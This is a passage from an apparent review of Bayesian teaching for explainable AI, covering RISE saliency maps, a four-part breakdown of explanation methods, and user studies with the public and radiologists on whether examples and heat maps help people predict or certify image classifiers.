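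The sampling differs quite a lot. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 × 7 grid, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, smoothly enlarge the grid to the image's size and shift it by a random amount. They avoid masking pixels independently because small changes to scattered pixels can cause large swings in a classifier's output, and because there are too many possible masks to sample well. They use 8,000 masks per image for ResNet-50, and the background is still noisy in some of their examples. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so the 1,000 masks in the barn study would leave nearly three times as much noise if the masks were otherwise alike.

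### The learner is the classifier

The learner model in this calculation is g, which is ResNet-50 itself, so the rule picks the pixels most likely to lead the classifier to its own label. The calculation doesn't include a model of a person. It doesn't include any learning either, because the network's parameters stay fixed while it classifies the masked images. The PLDA learner from the example search is also a machine, but it at least learns a category from the images that the participant sees.

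Averaging takes the method further from the teaching rule. The rule scores individual masks, but the person sees an average of them, which the learner model has never scored and which may not be a good mask even if the individual masks are.

The map also did not fully match the question participants answered. They had to predict the label that the PLDA version of the network gave, but the map came from the ordinary ResNet-50, which chooses among 1,000 categories instead of 100. On the barn photograph, the map showed which pixels raised the ordinary network's confidence in "Flagpole", whether or not that network would have chosen it. The map also did not account for the rival label, so a pixel that supported both "Flagpole" and "Barn" could still look important.

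Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately left people out of their evaluation. They argue that people should not judge a map by whether it matches what a person would mark, because a classifier may rely on the road to recognise a car, and a correct map should then highlight the road. They propose two automatic tests instead. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the label's probability, so a lower score is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image, and a higher score is better. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while LIME, another method that needs only the model's outputs, scored 0.122 and 0.694.

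These tests support RISE as a description of the classifier. They give no information about what a person will conclude from the map, which is what a theory of teaching should predict. (The maps in the barn study did change people's predictions, though not always for the better.)

### Four parts in every method

Yang, Folke and Shafto go well beyond the equivalence with RISE and argue that every method for explaining AI has the same four parts, including a learner model, even if its inventors never mention a learner. They support this by breaking down several well-known methods.

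| Method | Target inference | Explanation | Learner model | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | How the data in one category are distributed, as the model represents them | A small set of training images | A function that compares the set's distribution with the full one | The best set |
| RISE | The label of one image | A mask over the image | The target model | The weighted average |
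| SHAP | The model's output for one case, matched exactly | An importance value for each feature | A linear model that adds up the values, with two further constraints | The only solution |
| LIME | The model's decision boundary near one case | The weights of a simple linear model | A function that scores how well the simple boundary matches the real one | The best match |

MMD-critic also picks "criticisms", images that show what the typical examples leave out. In the decomposition, these are the images that make the two distributions differ as much as possible. This stretches the idea of teaching, since a teacher would normally choose examples that lead the learner towards the target.

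SHAP's constraints permit only one set of importance values, so the teacher's selection rule gives that set a probability of 1 and every other set a probability of 0.

The difficulty with LIME is in its last step, the display. A list of weights means little to most users, so LIME shows them the features with positive weights, such as regions of an image. In a footnote, Yang, Folke and Shafto call this display a second teaching problem and leave most of its parts unspecified. But the display is the only step a person sees, so LIME's "learner model" is used only before the person is involved.

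All these methods can be described as having a learner because the paper defines the term broadly. According to the paper, the learner model in much of the literature takes the form of a loss function, which measures how far an explanation falls short of the target. Any non-negative loss can be turned into a probability. If the learner's probability of reaching the target is e^(−loss), the explanation with the smallest loss becomes the most probable teaching choice. This is true whether or not people reason in a way that resembles the loss function, so the fact that a method fits the description is weak evidence that it teaches anyone anything.

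The same methods can also be described without a learner. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods, including RISE, SHAP and LIME, by three choices: how the method removes features from the input, which aspect of the model's behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. In their scheme, RISE sets pixels to zero, examines the prediction and takes the average output when a pixel is included. The scheme still led to findings that the separate methods did not suggest. For example, when they explained a model that predicts income from census data, several ways of removing features gave similar explanations, apparently because they all approximate the same probability distribution. The kind of average that RISE uses gave the results least like the others.

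### What the teaching description adds

Under the teaching description, if the learner model is good, explanations with high scores should move people towards the target inference, and those with low scores should move them away from it. The removal scheme can't give us this prediction, and a method that only outputs its best explanation gives us no way to predict the effects of bad ones. The barn study could test the prediction for sets of examples, because the researchers varied the sets' scores, but not for the maps, because each image had only one map.

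It also helps designers notice when a method's target differs from the user's task. Yang, Folke and Shafto point out that in some evaluations of LIME, people were asked which of two classifiers would work better on new data, although the method explains the behaviour of one classifier near one case. They suggest that the target could instead be the difference between the two classifiers' predictions. MMD-critic has a similar gap. It teaches the distribution of a category, but participants had to predict labels, so its designers added a nearest-neighbour classifier to link the two.

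Perhaps most usefully, the description includes a learner, which researchers can model more like a person. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) did this for saliency maps in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, using a model of how people read them. They also criticise the barn study, which all three had worked on. They write that it argued for learner models based on human psychology but used a neural network as the learner, and that the network's predictions correlated only weakly with people's responses.

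### Testing the parts separately

In software development, a unit test checks that one piece of a program gives the right output for a given input. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose similar tests for the parts of an explanation. They say these tests have to be user studies, because an explanation is supposed to change what a person believes. They describe a different test for each part, though they accept that the parts are only partly independent.

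Researchers could take a classifier's labels for three images from different categories, explain each label with sets of two, three or four examples, and measure how well people predict the labels. If the same label is the hardest to teach with every set, the target inference (the label) can be treated as independent of those explanations. If the order of difficulty changes between sets, the researchers have to test the target and the explanation together.

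Testing the medium of an explanation means measuring how easily people can process it. For instance, people interpret risks more accurately as natural frequencies ("3 in 100") than as conditional probabilities. More complex explanations take more effort but may convey more, so the right level of complexity depends on the target and the users' expertise.

To test the learner model, researchers would compare its calculated responses to a wide range of explanations, including ones that should mislead, with the responses of the intended users. They would also check the model's starting beliefs. Engineers and doctors may need different learner models.

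**The selection rule.** This needs no separate validation, on their account, because the other parts determine it completely.

For high-stakes uses, they suggest setting a pass mark in advance, such as users catching the AI's mistakes 95% of the time.

The attraction is that the number of tests would grow much more slowly than the number of methods. The six methods they break down contain five kinds of target, four kinds of explanation and five kinds of learner model, so 14 parts give up to 100 combinations. Some combinations are impossible because a target such as a model's internal parameters limits the learner to models of the same form. One combination they suggest is a small decision tree that matches a classifier's decision boundary around a single case, which takes its kind of explanation from one method and its target from another.

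### Does a working set of parts make a working whole?

Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that validated parts would support a new combination "even absent a holistic testing of the system". They admit that researchers rarely evaluate the parts, and they leave whether such combinations are valid to future research. They report no case in which the approach worked.

There are good reasons to doubt that testing the parts of an explanation separately is enough. Software developers also test pieces of a program together, because pieces that work alone often fail in combination. The parts of an explanation depend on each other even more than the parts of a well-designed program do. The learner model connects a particular kind of explanation to a particular kind of target, so any test of it involves both. A learner model that predicts how people respond to four photographs gives no indication of how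 they will respond to a heat map.

The selection rule also needs more testing than the proposal allows. A learner model might pass a test on ordinary example sets, but the search could then pick untested extreme sets, like those the PLDA learner favours.

Covert and colleagues provide some evidence that parts can interfere with each other. They built and compared 80 combinations of their three choices, 68 of them new. A common way to measure a feature's influence is to remove it alone and see what changes. One of the better ways to simulate removal is to train a second model to match the original's outputs when some features are hidden. When they combined the two on a handwritten digit, the map was mostly noise, because removing a single pixel had a negligible effect on the model. They compared the explanations by computer and did not run a user study, so the experiment doesn't cover any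 further interactions that a person's interpretation could add.

*Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021) gives an idea of what recombination looks like in practice. It adapts RISE to systems that draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. In the teaching framework, this changes the target inference from a label to a label and a location. The method keeps the random masks and the weighted average, but a detector's output can't serve directly as a weight the way a classifier's probability can. Instead, it weights each mask by how closely the detections on the masked image match the one being explained.

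RISE is still used without the teaching interpretation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks per image, as a control for explanation methods that depend on a network's internal structure. If those methods do no better than RISE, access to the network's internals has not made their explanations more faithful to the model. RISE suits this purpose because it treats the network as a black box and needs no assumptions about who will look at the map.

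## Do the chosen examples help ordinary people predict an image classifier?

A teaching set can score highly with the learner model and still teach a person nothing, so the method needs tests with people. Between 2018 and 2021, the Rutgers group ran three such studies with members of the public. In each, participants looked at a picture and guessed which of two labels a classifier had given it.

### A first attempt with children's faces

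Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, used 484 photographs of children whose faces showed one of six emotions, such as anger or surprise. The target model, a PLDA classifier without a neural network underneath, worked on greyscale images compressed to 75 numbers each.

On each trial, participants saw a target face next to two rows of three example faces, marked only "Category A" and "Category B". They predicted which category a robot would choose for the target. The researchers did not tell them that the categories were emotions. One group saw the example sets with the highest teaching probability, another saw random sets, and a third saw the sets with the lowest.

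| Example sets | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Highest teaching probability | 72.5% |
| Random | 69.3% |
| Lowest teaching probability | 66.6% |

The order matches the theory, and the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but Vong and colleagues call the effects relatively small. The best sets beat random ones by about three percentage points. The study had no group without examples, so we can't tell whether even the best sets were better than no examples. The learner model's confidence in the classifier's answer correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who gave that answer, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in that share.

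Vong and colleagues suspected that their selection method was too general. They had chosen the examples that best conveyed each category's average face, ignoring both the target face and the rival category. As a result, some supposedly unhelpful sets worked well on particular trials, for both the learner model and people. They suggested scoring each set by how well the learner model would do on the specific trial, and the group selected examples this way in its later studies. They also suspected that participants already had firm ideas about facial expressions, which three photographs could hardly change.

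The analysis covered 88 of the 120 trials, because in the others the classifier had chosen neither of the two categories offered. The classifier was right on 78 of those 88, whereas the next study used mostly classifier errors.

### The 2021 experiment

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 25 who had spent less than a second per trial, which left 631. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked them to guess its answers. Each person made 150 guesses without feedback in a session of about 15 minutes, or roughly six seconds per guess. The screen showed up to ten pictures at a time: the target image, four examples, and a saliency map for each of these five.

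The pictures came from 100 ImageNet categories, made up of those on which the classifier did very well, those on which it did very badly, and those it most often confused with either. The researchers drew 50 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and 100 that it had mislabelled. The robot was therefore wrong on two thirds of the trials, although participants had heard only that it "sometimes" made mistakes.

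The participants fell into 15 groups, which differed in what the screen showed:

- **Labels:** the real category names, or "Category A" and "Category B".
- **Examples:** none, four helpful ones, or four "random" ones.
- **Saliency maps:** none, a colour overlay, or a blur.

These options give 18 combinations. The researchers left out the three that had neither real names nor examples, because participants could only have guessed.

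The scores of the "random" examples were spread evenly, so this condition contained as many sets that should mislead the learner as sets that should help it. An ordinary random draw would not guarantee that balance.

### What the full explanation changed

The main comparison is between 66 people who saw category names, helpful examples and maps, and 76 people who saw only the names. The table also includes two imaginary participants Yang and colleagues use as reference points. One flips a coin, and the other always picks the true label, assuming the classifier did too.

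| | Names only | Full explanation | Coin flip | Always picks the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 49.8% | 55.0% | 50% | 33% |
| Sensitivity (classifier right) | 85.3% | 78.9% | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity (classifier wrong) | 32.5% | 44.0% | 50% | 0% |

All three differences between the real groups were statistically significant. People who saw the full explanation spotted more of the classifier's mistakes, but they also more often suspected a mistake where there was none. Overall, they gained about five percentage points.

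The group without explanations predicted the classifier no better than chance, and the group with them did only slightly better. When the classifier was wrong, people usually expected it to be right, even with names, examples and maps on the screen.

Confusion that led people to guess cannot fully explain why both sensitivity and specificity moved closer to 50% when people saw the explanations. Enough random guessing to lower sensitivity from 85.3% to 78.9% would have raised specificity from 32.5% to only about 36%, but the observed specificity was 44.0%.

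But the explanations mostly made people more willing to predict a mistake, and only slightly better at telling which pictures the classifier had got wrong. Without explanations, people chose the true label 85.3% of the time when the classifier was right and 67.5% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of about 18 points. With explanations, the figures were 78.9% and 56.0%, a gap of about 23 points.

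The effect also varied a lot from person to person. Participants without explanations clustered together at high sensitivity and low specificity, while those with explanations were much more spread out.

### Belief projection

Yang and colleagues attribute the low specificity to belief projection. They connect it with research finding that people often start from their own preferences and judgements when they guess someone else's.

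If people project their own opinions onto the classifier, they should predict it best on easy pictures it gets right and worst on easy pictures it gets wrong. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier has no firm opinion to project, so they may be more open to the idea that the classifier made a mistake. To test this, the researchers asked seven other people whether they could match the images to the names in each category pair. Each pair's familiarity score was the share who said yes.

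The researchers analysed the answers with logistic regression. Its coefficients (β) show how strongly a factor raises or lowers the odds of a correct prediction, with zero meaning no effect. Familiarity was associated with better predictions when the classifier was right (β = 1.10) and worse predictions when it was wrong (β = −0.92), as expected under belief projection.

The same pattern would appear if some participants ignored the robot and named what they saw themselves, which is a tempting shortcut in a fast, paid task. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because Yang and colleagues never asked participants for their own view of a picture. They used the true label instead, which is reasonable for barns but less so for terriers, since many people can't tell the breeds apart.

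This stand-in also limits one of their arguments. They report that maps made people less accurate at labelling the images, as well as changing their predictions of the classifier, and take this as a sign that maps pull people away from their own judgement. But in a two-choice task, an answer that matches the true label is a correct prediction of the classifier when the classifier is right and an incorrect one when it is wrong. The accuracy coefficients therefore repeat the fidelity coefficients, with the sign reversed where the classifier is wrong, and add no further evidence.

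Belief projection is also a sensible strategy when the classifier is good. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who always picks the true label will predict its output correctly 90% of the time. The strategy failed here because the researchers had filled the test with images the classifier got wrong.

### Maps and examples do different things

The full explanation combined several elements, so Yang and colleagues compared the groups to find out which ones mattered.

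| Comparison | Classifier right (β) | Classifier wrong (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Maps against no maps | −0.56 | 0.43 |
| Any examples against none | −0.13 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Helpful examples against "random" ones | 0.77 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Real names against "A" and "B" | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Maps made people better at predicting the classifier's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. Yang and colleagues describe the harm as smaller than the benefit, although its coefficient is larger. Both can be true because the same change in odds moves a percentage less when that percentage is already near 100%. Applied to the group that saw only names, these coefficients would raise specificity (accuracy when the classifier was wrong) from about 33% to 43% and lower sensitivity (accuracy when it was right) from about 85% to 77%.

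The colour overlay and the blur had almost the same effect, with no significant difference between them. The researchers had designed the blur because the overlay's colours can clash with the image and leave unimportant regions visible.

Yang and colleagues suggest that maps work by showing when the classifier relies on something odd. This may be an irrelevant feature, or one that both categories share, such as the thin metal strips found in both electric fans and buckles. Consistent with this, maps weakened the link between familiarity and people's answers. With maps, people were more willing to predict a mistake on pictures they would have found easy themselves.

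However, the experiment had no group that saw meaningless maps. Participants may have read the maps as intended, or any strange pattern over a photograph of a barn may have been enough to make them doubt the robot.

Showing people examples made no significant difference on average, partly because the effect depended on how familiar the categories were. When the classifier was right, examples helped with unfamiliar categories and hurt with familiar ones, and when it was wrong the pattern reversed. Four photographs may show people what two unfamiliar dog breeds look like, but they add little to what people already know about barns and flagpoles.

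When the classifier was right, people who saw helpful sets of examples predicted it much better than people who saw "random" ones. But it isn't clear how much of this gap comes from the helpful sets improving predictions and how much from the "random" ones misleading people. The two groups were almost the same size, and together they did slightly worse than people who saw no examples. A rough calculation from the coefficients suggests that only about a third of the gap is benefit from the helpful sets and the rest is harm from the "random" ones.

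The main result, the rise in specificity from 32.5% to 44.0%, therefore depends mostly on the maps, since helpful examples barely changed people's predictions of errors. This matters for the theory because the maps used the classifier itself as the learner model, and only the examples used a separate model of a learner. The examples helped mainly on trials where most people would have given the right answer anyway.

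### Did the learner model know which examples would work?

The "random" condition also let the researchers test whether the learner model's scores predict how people respond, including to example sets that should mislead them.

Yang and colleagues analyzed the 62,820 answers from people who had seen examples, first predicting fidelity from whether the classifier was right and its accuracy on the category. Adding simulated fidelity improved the fit, and allowing the effects to differ between correct and incorrect classifications improved it far more. In the final model, simulated fidelity predicted people's answers when the classifier was right (β = 0.77) but had no detectable relation to them when it was wrong (β = −0.01, p = 0.89).

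The result for errors means that, across photographs like the mislabelled barn, sets that should have led a learner to "Flagpole" did no better with people than sets that should have led them to "Barn". (The likely reasons have to do with how the learner model differs from a person.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that their teacher is "well-calibrated to human users" and can identify both helpful and harmful explanations. The data support this for one third of the trials. On the other two thirds, where users most need an explanation, the learner model's score did not predict what people would do.

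People predicted the classifier's answers better on categories where it was more accurate, which suggests that people and the network find the same categories difficult. This makes the network a plausible model of how people see the images, but it doesn't show that people and the network learn the same thing from four examples.

Everyone in the helpful condition saw the same 150 trials, and everyone in the "random" condition saw another 150. The regressions allowed for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so it is easy to overrate the precision of these estimates. The small p-values are good evidence that other people would respond to these pictures in the same way, but weaker evidence that the results would hold for other pictures.

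In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed 74 new participants an image, its category and two pairs of examples from that category, and asked which pair had influenced the AI more. Participants chose the helpful pair over a misleading one 64% of the time, but over a random one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The random pairs were ordinary draws from the training images, so this is a fairer comparison than the "random" condition in the main study. Both preferences were stronger for unfamiliar categories.

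### What if the classifier is usually right?

The full explanation raised overall fidelity in a test where the classifier was wrong two thirds of the time. A classifier in real use would normally be right much more often, so the explanation would improve people's predictions less often and worsen them more often.

The following calculation is arithmetic from the published figures and not a result that Yang and colleagues report. If the classifier is right on a share p of cases, overall fidelity is

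p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

The explanation lowers sensitivity by 6.4 points and raises specificity by 11.4 points. If p is the share of positive cases, the effects on overall accuracy cancel when 6.4p = 11.4(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.64.

| Classifier right on | Fidelity without explanation | Fidelity with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 33% of cases (the study) | 50% | 56% |
| 53% | 60% | 62% |
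| 64% | 66% | 66% |
| 80% | 75% | 72% |
| 95% | 83% | 77% |

The 53% row matches the accuracy of the PLDA version of ResNet-50 across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. At that accuracy, the explanation would still help people a little. If the classifier is right in more than about 64% of cases, people would predict it better without the explanation.

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with the explanation runs from 71.6% to 84.8%, so the break-even point could lie anywhere from about 46% to 96%, with the other figures held fixed. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a different mix of cases. This is more plausible because participants received no feedback and so had little chance to learn how often the classifier was wrong. But the photographs came from a pool that deliberately included the classifier's hardest categories, and people might respond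 differently to a more typical selection.

Overall fidelity also counts every wrong prediction equally. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the explanation would lead people to catch about 2.3 more errors per 100 cases, but also to suspect about 5.1 more correct answers. That would be worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false suspicion, as it may be when the user can easily check a doubtful case.

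### Photographs that fool the classifier

The adversarial study by Folke and colleagues tested the explanations on errors where belief projection should mislead people most, because people find the photographs easy to identify. For example, the classifier labeled one photograph of an accordion "breastplate".

For each of 30 categories, the researchers chose one photograph that the classifier labelled correctly, one ordinary photograph that it mislabelled, and one adversarial photograph that it mislabelled. They left out one ordinary error because the search had failed for it, so 89 trials remained. About two thirds of these were classifier errors, as in the previous study. The 160 participants were split evenly into four groups, which saw no explanation, only maps, only examples, or both maps and examples.

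Folke and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients. Converting these into percentages gives the approximate fidelity of a typical participant on a typical category:

| | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial errors | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Correct classifications | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

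Without explanations, people almost always predicted the classifier's correct answers but failed to predict about three quarters of its errors. Adversarial errors were no harder to predict than ordinary ones, as belief projection implies, because people expect the classifier to give the true label in both cases.

Maps helped more than examples, and they helped significantly more on adversarial errors than on ordinary ones. Folke and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to rely on stranger features when an adversarial photograph fools it, so the map makes the error easier to spot. Showing both kinds of explanation was slightly worse than showing maps alone. Even with maps, people missed about half of the adversarial errors.

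Folke and colleagues write that maps improved predictions on adversarial images about four times as much as examples did, but the ratio in their own results is closer to two. Their coefficients are 1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, a ratio of 2.2. In percentage points, the gains are about 23 and 10, a ratio of 2.4.

Every kind of explanation made people worse at predicting the classifier when it was right. Examples reduced accuracy the most, even though every set had passed the learner model's threshold of 0.8. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which helpful examples beat "random" ones on these cases. Both results could hold if the earlier benefit came mainly from avoiding misleading sets, but they leave little reason to think that well-chosen examples reliably beat no examples. The studies also used different learner models and photographs, and people in this study had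 almost no room to improve on the cases the classifier got right.

Here, the same break-even calculation suggests that maps would raise overall fidelity on ordinary photographs if the classifier were right less than about 86% of the time. Examples would raise it only if the classifier were right less than about a third of the time. At 76%, which is close to the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, maps would raise fidelity from about 81% to 82%, and examples would lower it to about 75%. These figures are rough because they depend on small differences near 100%. Still, both studies suggest that there is a better case for using maps than examples to catch errors, and that neither helps much when the classifier is usually right.

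### How the results compare with other studies of heat maps

The Rutgers findings on maps broadly agree with a later review. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, collected 68 user studies of saliency maps for images from a literature search in February 2024. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 55% found some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% no effect in at least one condition. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could report several outcomes. These percentages don't show how large the effects were. Müller also set no quality threshold, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

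Müller found that the task mattered most. When people had to judge what the AI was doing, as in the Rutgers studies, maps tended to help when the AI was wrong and had no effect or did harm when it was right. This supports the pattern in the barn study, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because two of the four studies Müller cites for the benefit on wrong answers came from the Rutgers group.

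In other studies in the review, maps helped people discover that a classifier relied on the wrong part of an image, such as a background that happened to accompany an object in the training data. They did not help when a classifier confused two categories that look alike, such as two species of fox. With the foxes, the map probably highlights the same part of the animal whether the answer is right or wrong, so the highlighted location doesn't reveal the mistake.

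The review also includes evidence on whether people read the maps or simply become suspicious. In several studies, deliberately distorting the maps changed people's performance little, which suggests that the content doesn't always matter. But in one study, people saw maps that marked visually striking regions and had nothing to do with the classifier. They predicted the classifier worse than people who saw no maps, and people did better with real maps. So the content probably mattered in at least some tasks like the Rutgers ones.

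More troublingly, maps made people more likely to agree with the AI in several of the studies Müller reviewed, even when the AI was wrong, but made people more doubtful in the Rutgers studies. One possible reason is that Rutgers participants had to work out the classifier's answer without seeing it, whereas participants in some of the other studies saw the answer and decided whether to accept it. A plausible-looking map next to an answer may make the answer seem better supported. People usually see the AI's answer in ordinary use, so the Rutgers task may overstate how much scepticism maps would produce.

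The review is less favourable to maps than the adversarial study is. In most direct comparisons, other kinds of explanation did better than maps. Maps also did better when combined with information about what the AI had recognised in the highlighted area, such as similar example images. Folke and colleagues found no such benefit, possibly because their examples illustrated whole categories rather than the highlighted region.

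Müller found little convincing evidence that saliency maps helped when people had to judge the image itself with the AI as an aid. Any benefits usually appeared when the AI was right, whereas in prediction tasks they usually appeared when it was wrong. How much an explanation helps people predict a classifier's answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it would improve the decisions they make with the classifier.

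Learning to recognise new categories was an exception. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Aodha et al., 2018) describes a computer system that taught people difficult image categories and gave feedback highlighting the parts of each image responsible for its label. On average, these learners did better on a later test than learners taught with existing methods. Like Bayesian teaching, the method models how the learner takes in the explanation. But it taught people the correct labels and gave them feedback as they learned, whereas participants in the barn study had to learn a classifier's mistakes from a few pictures and never found out whether their guesses were right.

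## Do they help doctors judge a medical-imaging model?

Doctors can diagnose an X-ray themselves, so an explanation helps them mainly if it shows when to accept an AI system's answer and when to overrule it. Folke and colleagues tested Bayesian teaching for this purpose in 2021, using the AlbuNet pneumothorax detector and its four-parameter learner model.

The eight participants were six radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) from Guy's and St Thomas's Hospital in London, one resident from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a medical student. The residents averaged three years of radiology experience.

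### What the doctors did

Each participant worked through three blocks of eight X-rays online. In each block, the AI had been right about four X-rays (two with pneumothorax and two without) and wrong about four (two false alarms and two missed cases of pneumothorax).

The prediction block always came first, and each trial had five steps.

1. Participants rated the X-ray from 0 (certainly no pneumothorax) to 100 (certainly pneumothorax). They could zoom in and invert the colours, and had no time limit.
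2. They looked at the four example X-rays, one at a time, always in the same order: a correct positive, a correct negative, a false alarm and a missed case. For each example, they saw the true diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis, the AI's probability and a heat map.
3. They saw the AI's heat map for the original X-ray.
4. They predicted the AI's diagnosis on the same 0 to 100 scale, with their own rating and small copies of all the images still on the screen.
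5. They found out whether their prediction was right.

The two certification blocks followed, in random order. This time participants saw the AI's diagnosis for each X-ray. They said whether they would certify the AI for images similar to the one shown and whether they agreed with its diagnosis, and they explained their choice. One block showed the four examples as well as the heat maps, and the other showed only the heat map of the X-ray being judged. The researchers had matched the 16 X-rays in pairs of similar images with the same type of AI result, and one image from each pair went into each block.

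### Predicting the AI's diagnosis

On average, participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis on six of the eight X-rays, with scores ranging from five to seven. A participant who guessed would score about four, as would one who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed that the AI had done the same.

However, doctors who misread the same X-rays as the AI can score more than four through belief projection alone. The participants found these X-rays hard, and their own ratings were on average only 21 points higher when pneumothorax was present than when it was absent. Folke and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for each participant's own rating. The AI's actual diagnosis still helped to explain participants' predictions, so they were doing more than projecting their own beliefs.

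The effect depended on what the doctor believed. When the AI had found no pneumothorax, participants' predictions were unrelated to their own ratings. When it had found one, their predictions rose by 0.37 points for each point on their own rating. For a doctor certain that the X-ray was clear, the regression estimate of the prediction is only 12 points higher when the AI had found a pneumothorax than when it had not (95% interval −2 to 27). The estimated gap is about 31 points for an undecided doctor and about 49 for one certain of a pneumothorax.

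Folke and colleagues cite the 12-point gap as a sign that the explanations worked, but its interval includes zero. It is also the most important gap for detecting false alarms, where the AI reports a pneumothorax but the doctor sees a clear lung. The evidence is better for the AI's misses, because doctors who saw a pneumothorax did not assume that the AI had detected it too.

They also conclude that doctors relied on their own diagnoses when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. This doesn't follow from the regression, which included the AI's diagnosis but not whether that diagnosis was correct.

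### Certifying the AI

The eight participants made 128 certification decisions, half on correct diagnoses and half on wrong ones.

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 46 | 25 |
| Not certified | 18 | 39 |

Participants certified the AI on 72% of the cases it got right and 39% of the cases it got wrong. In the regression, the odds of certification were 5.12 times as high when the AI was correct, with a 95% interval from 2.21 to 10.72. Folke and colleagues found no reliable difference between the blocks with and without examples, and a model that included the examples predicted the decisions slightly worse than one that left them out.

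Participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong diagnosis, they cited agreement with the AI as a reason, so they had probably made the same mistake. Three participants certified the AI despite disagreeing with it. Their comments suggest they thought its overall answer was right but that it was too confident, or not confident enough, about another part of the lung.

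Some participants refused to certify the AI for the kinds of reasons an explanation ought to encourage. They objected that it had looked in the wrong place, or that it had done badly on a type of case, such as lungs with previous surgery. They were willing to withhold certification for similar images even if the AI had got this one right. These comments illustrate such reasoning, but there are too few to show how often doctors reason like this or whether the explanations prompted it.

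### What the experiment can show

According to the abstract, doctors who saw the explanations "successfully predict the AI's diagnostic decisions", and their certifications indicate "appropriate trust". The first statement is accurate, but we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations contributed, because everyone in the prediction block saw both examples and heat maps.

The heat maps alone might account for the result. Unlike the maps in the barn study, they showed AlbuNet's probability for each pixel, from black for 0 to white for 1, and the target model bases its diagnosis on these probabilities. Even without examples, a doctor could guess that the AI had found nothing if the map was almost black, or that it had found something if there was a bright patch. Participants also learned after each trial whether they had been right, so they could have improved through feedback.

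Certification has a similar problem, because doctors who could read X-rays reasonably well would approve the AI more often when it was right even without an explanation. Both certification blocks included heat maps, so the odds ratio of 5.12 mixes any effect of the maps with the doctors' own skill. Agreement drove most decisions, which suggests that skill played a large part.

The comparison between the certification blocks is the only controlled test of the examples, and it found no effect. But the test was weak. Each block had only 32 decisions on correct diagnoses and 32 on wrong ones, so a difference of around 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. Everyone had also already studied 32 example X-rays in the prediction block, and about half of the participants would have seen another 32 before they reached the block without examples. If the examples had taught them something general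 about the AI, they could still have used it in that block.

The test also differs from ordinary use because the AI was wrong on half of the cases by design. At the detector's usual accuracy of about 90%, doctors who certified it at the same rates as in the test would make the appropriate choice about 71% of the time, compared with about 90% for a doctor who always certified it. Like the break-even figures for the barn study, this calculation assumes that people would behave as they did in the test and counts every mistake equally.

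Folke and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was modest and that they had tested only one disease and one type of image. They wrote that they were looking for more participants and designing versions for other conditions, such as melanoma and breast cancer, and other types of scan, such as CT.

### A larger trial of heat maps

Other researchers have run much larger experiments with clinicians, but without using a learner model to select the explanations. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, supplied the missing comparison group by giving all participants the same AI advice but only half of them an explanation. In their medical experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.5 years in the job, looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained lesions. One group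 saw the AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100, and the other saw the same score with a heat map.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with lesions and the accuracy on images without them, by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists went from correctly calling about 68% of clear X-rays clear to about 77%.

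Radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with heat maps than without them, because they became more inclined to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but that was true only in their other experiment, in which 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards. The workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps, compared with 86.4% without.

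The difference in overruling may not be reliable, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The difference does fit Müller's observation that maps often make people agree with an AI when they can see its answer. One possible reason the factory workers did better is that a missing component is easy to recognise once a map points to it, whereas a faint shadow on a lung may still be ambiguous.

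The experiment gives much better evidence than the pneumothorax study that an explanation can improve doctors' decisions, but it measured a different outcome. The radiologists had to find lesions. They did not have to predict the AI's output or say where it was likely to fail. The heat maps could help by directing attention to part of the image without improving the radiologists' understanding of the AI.

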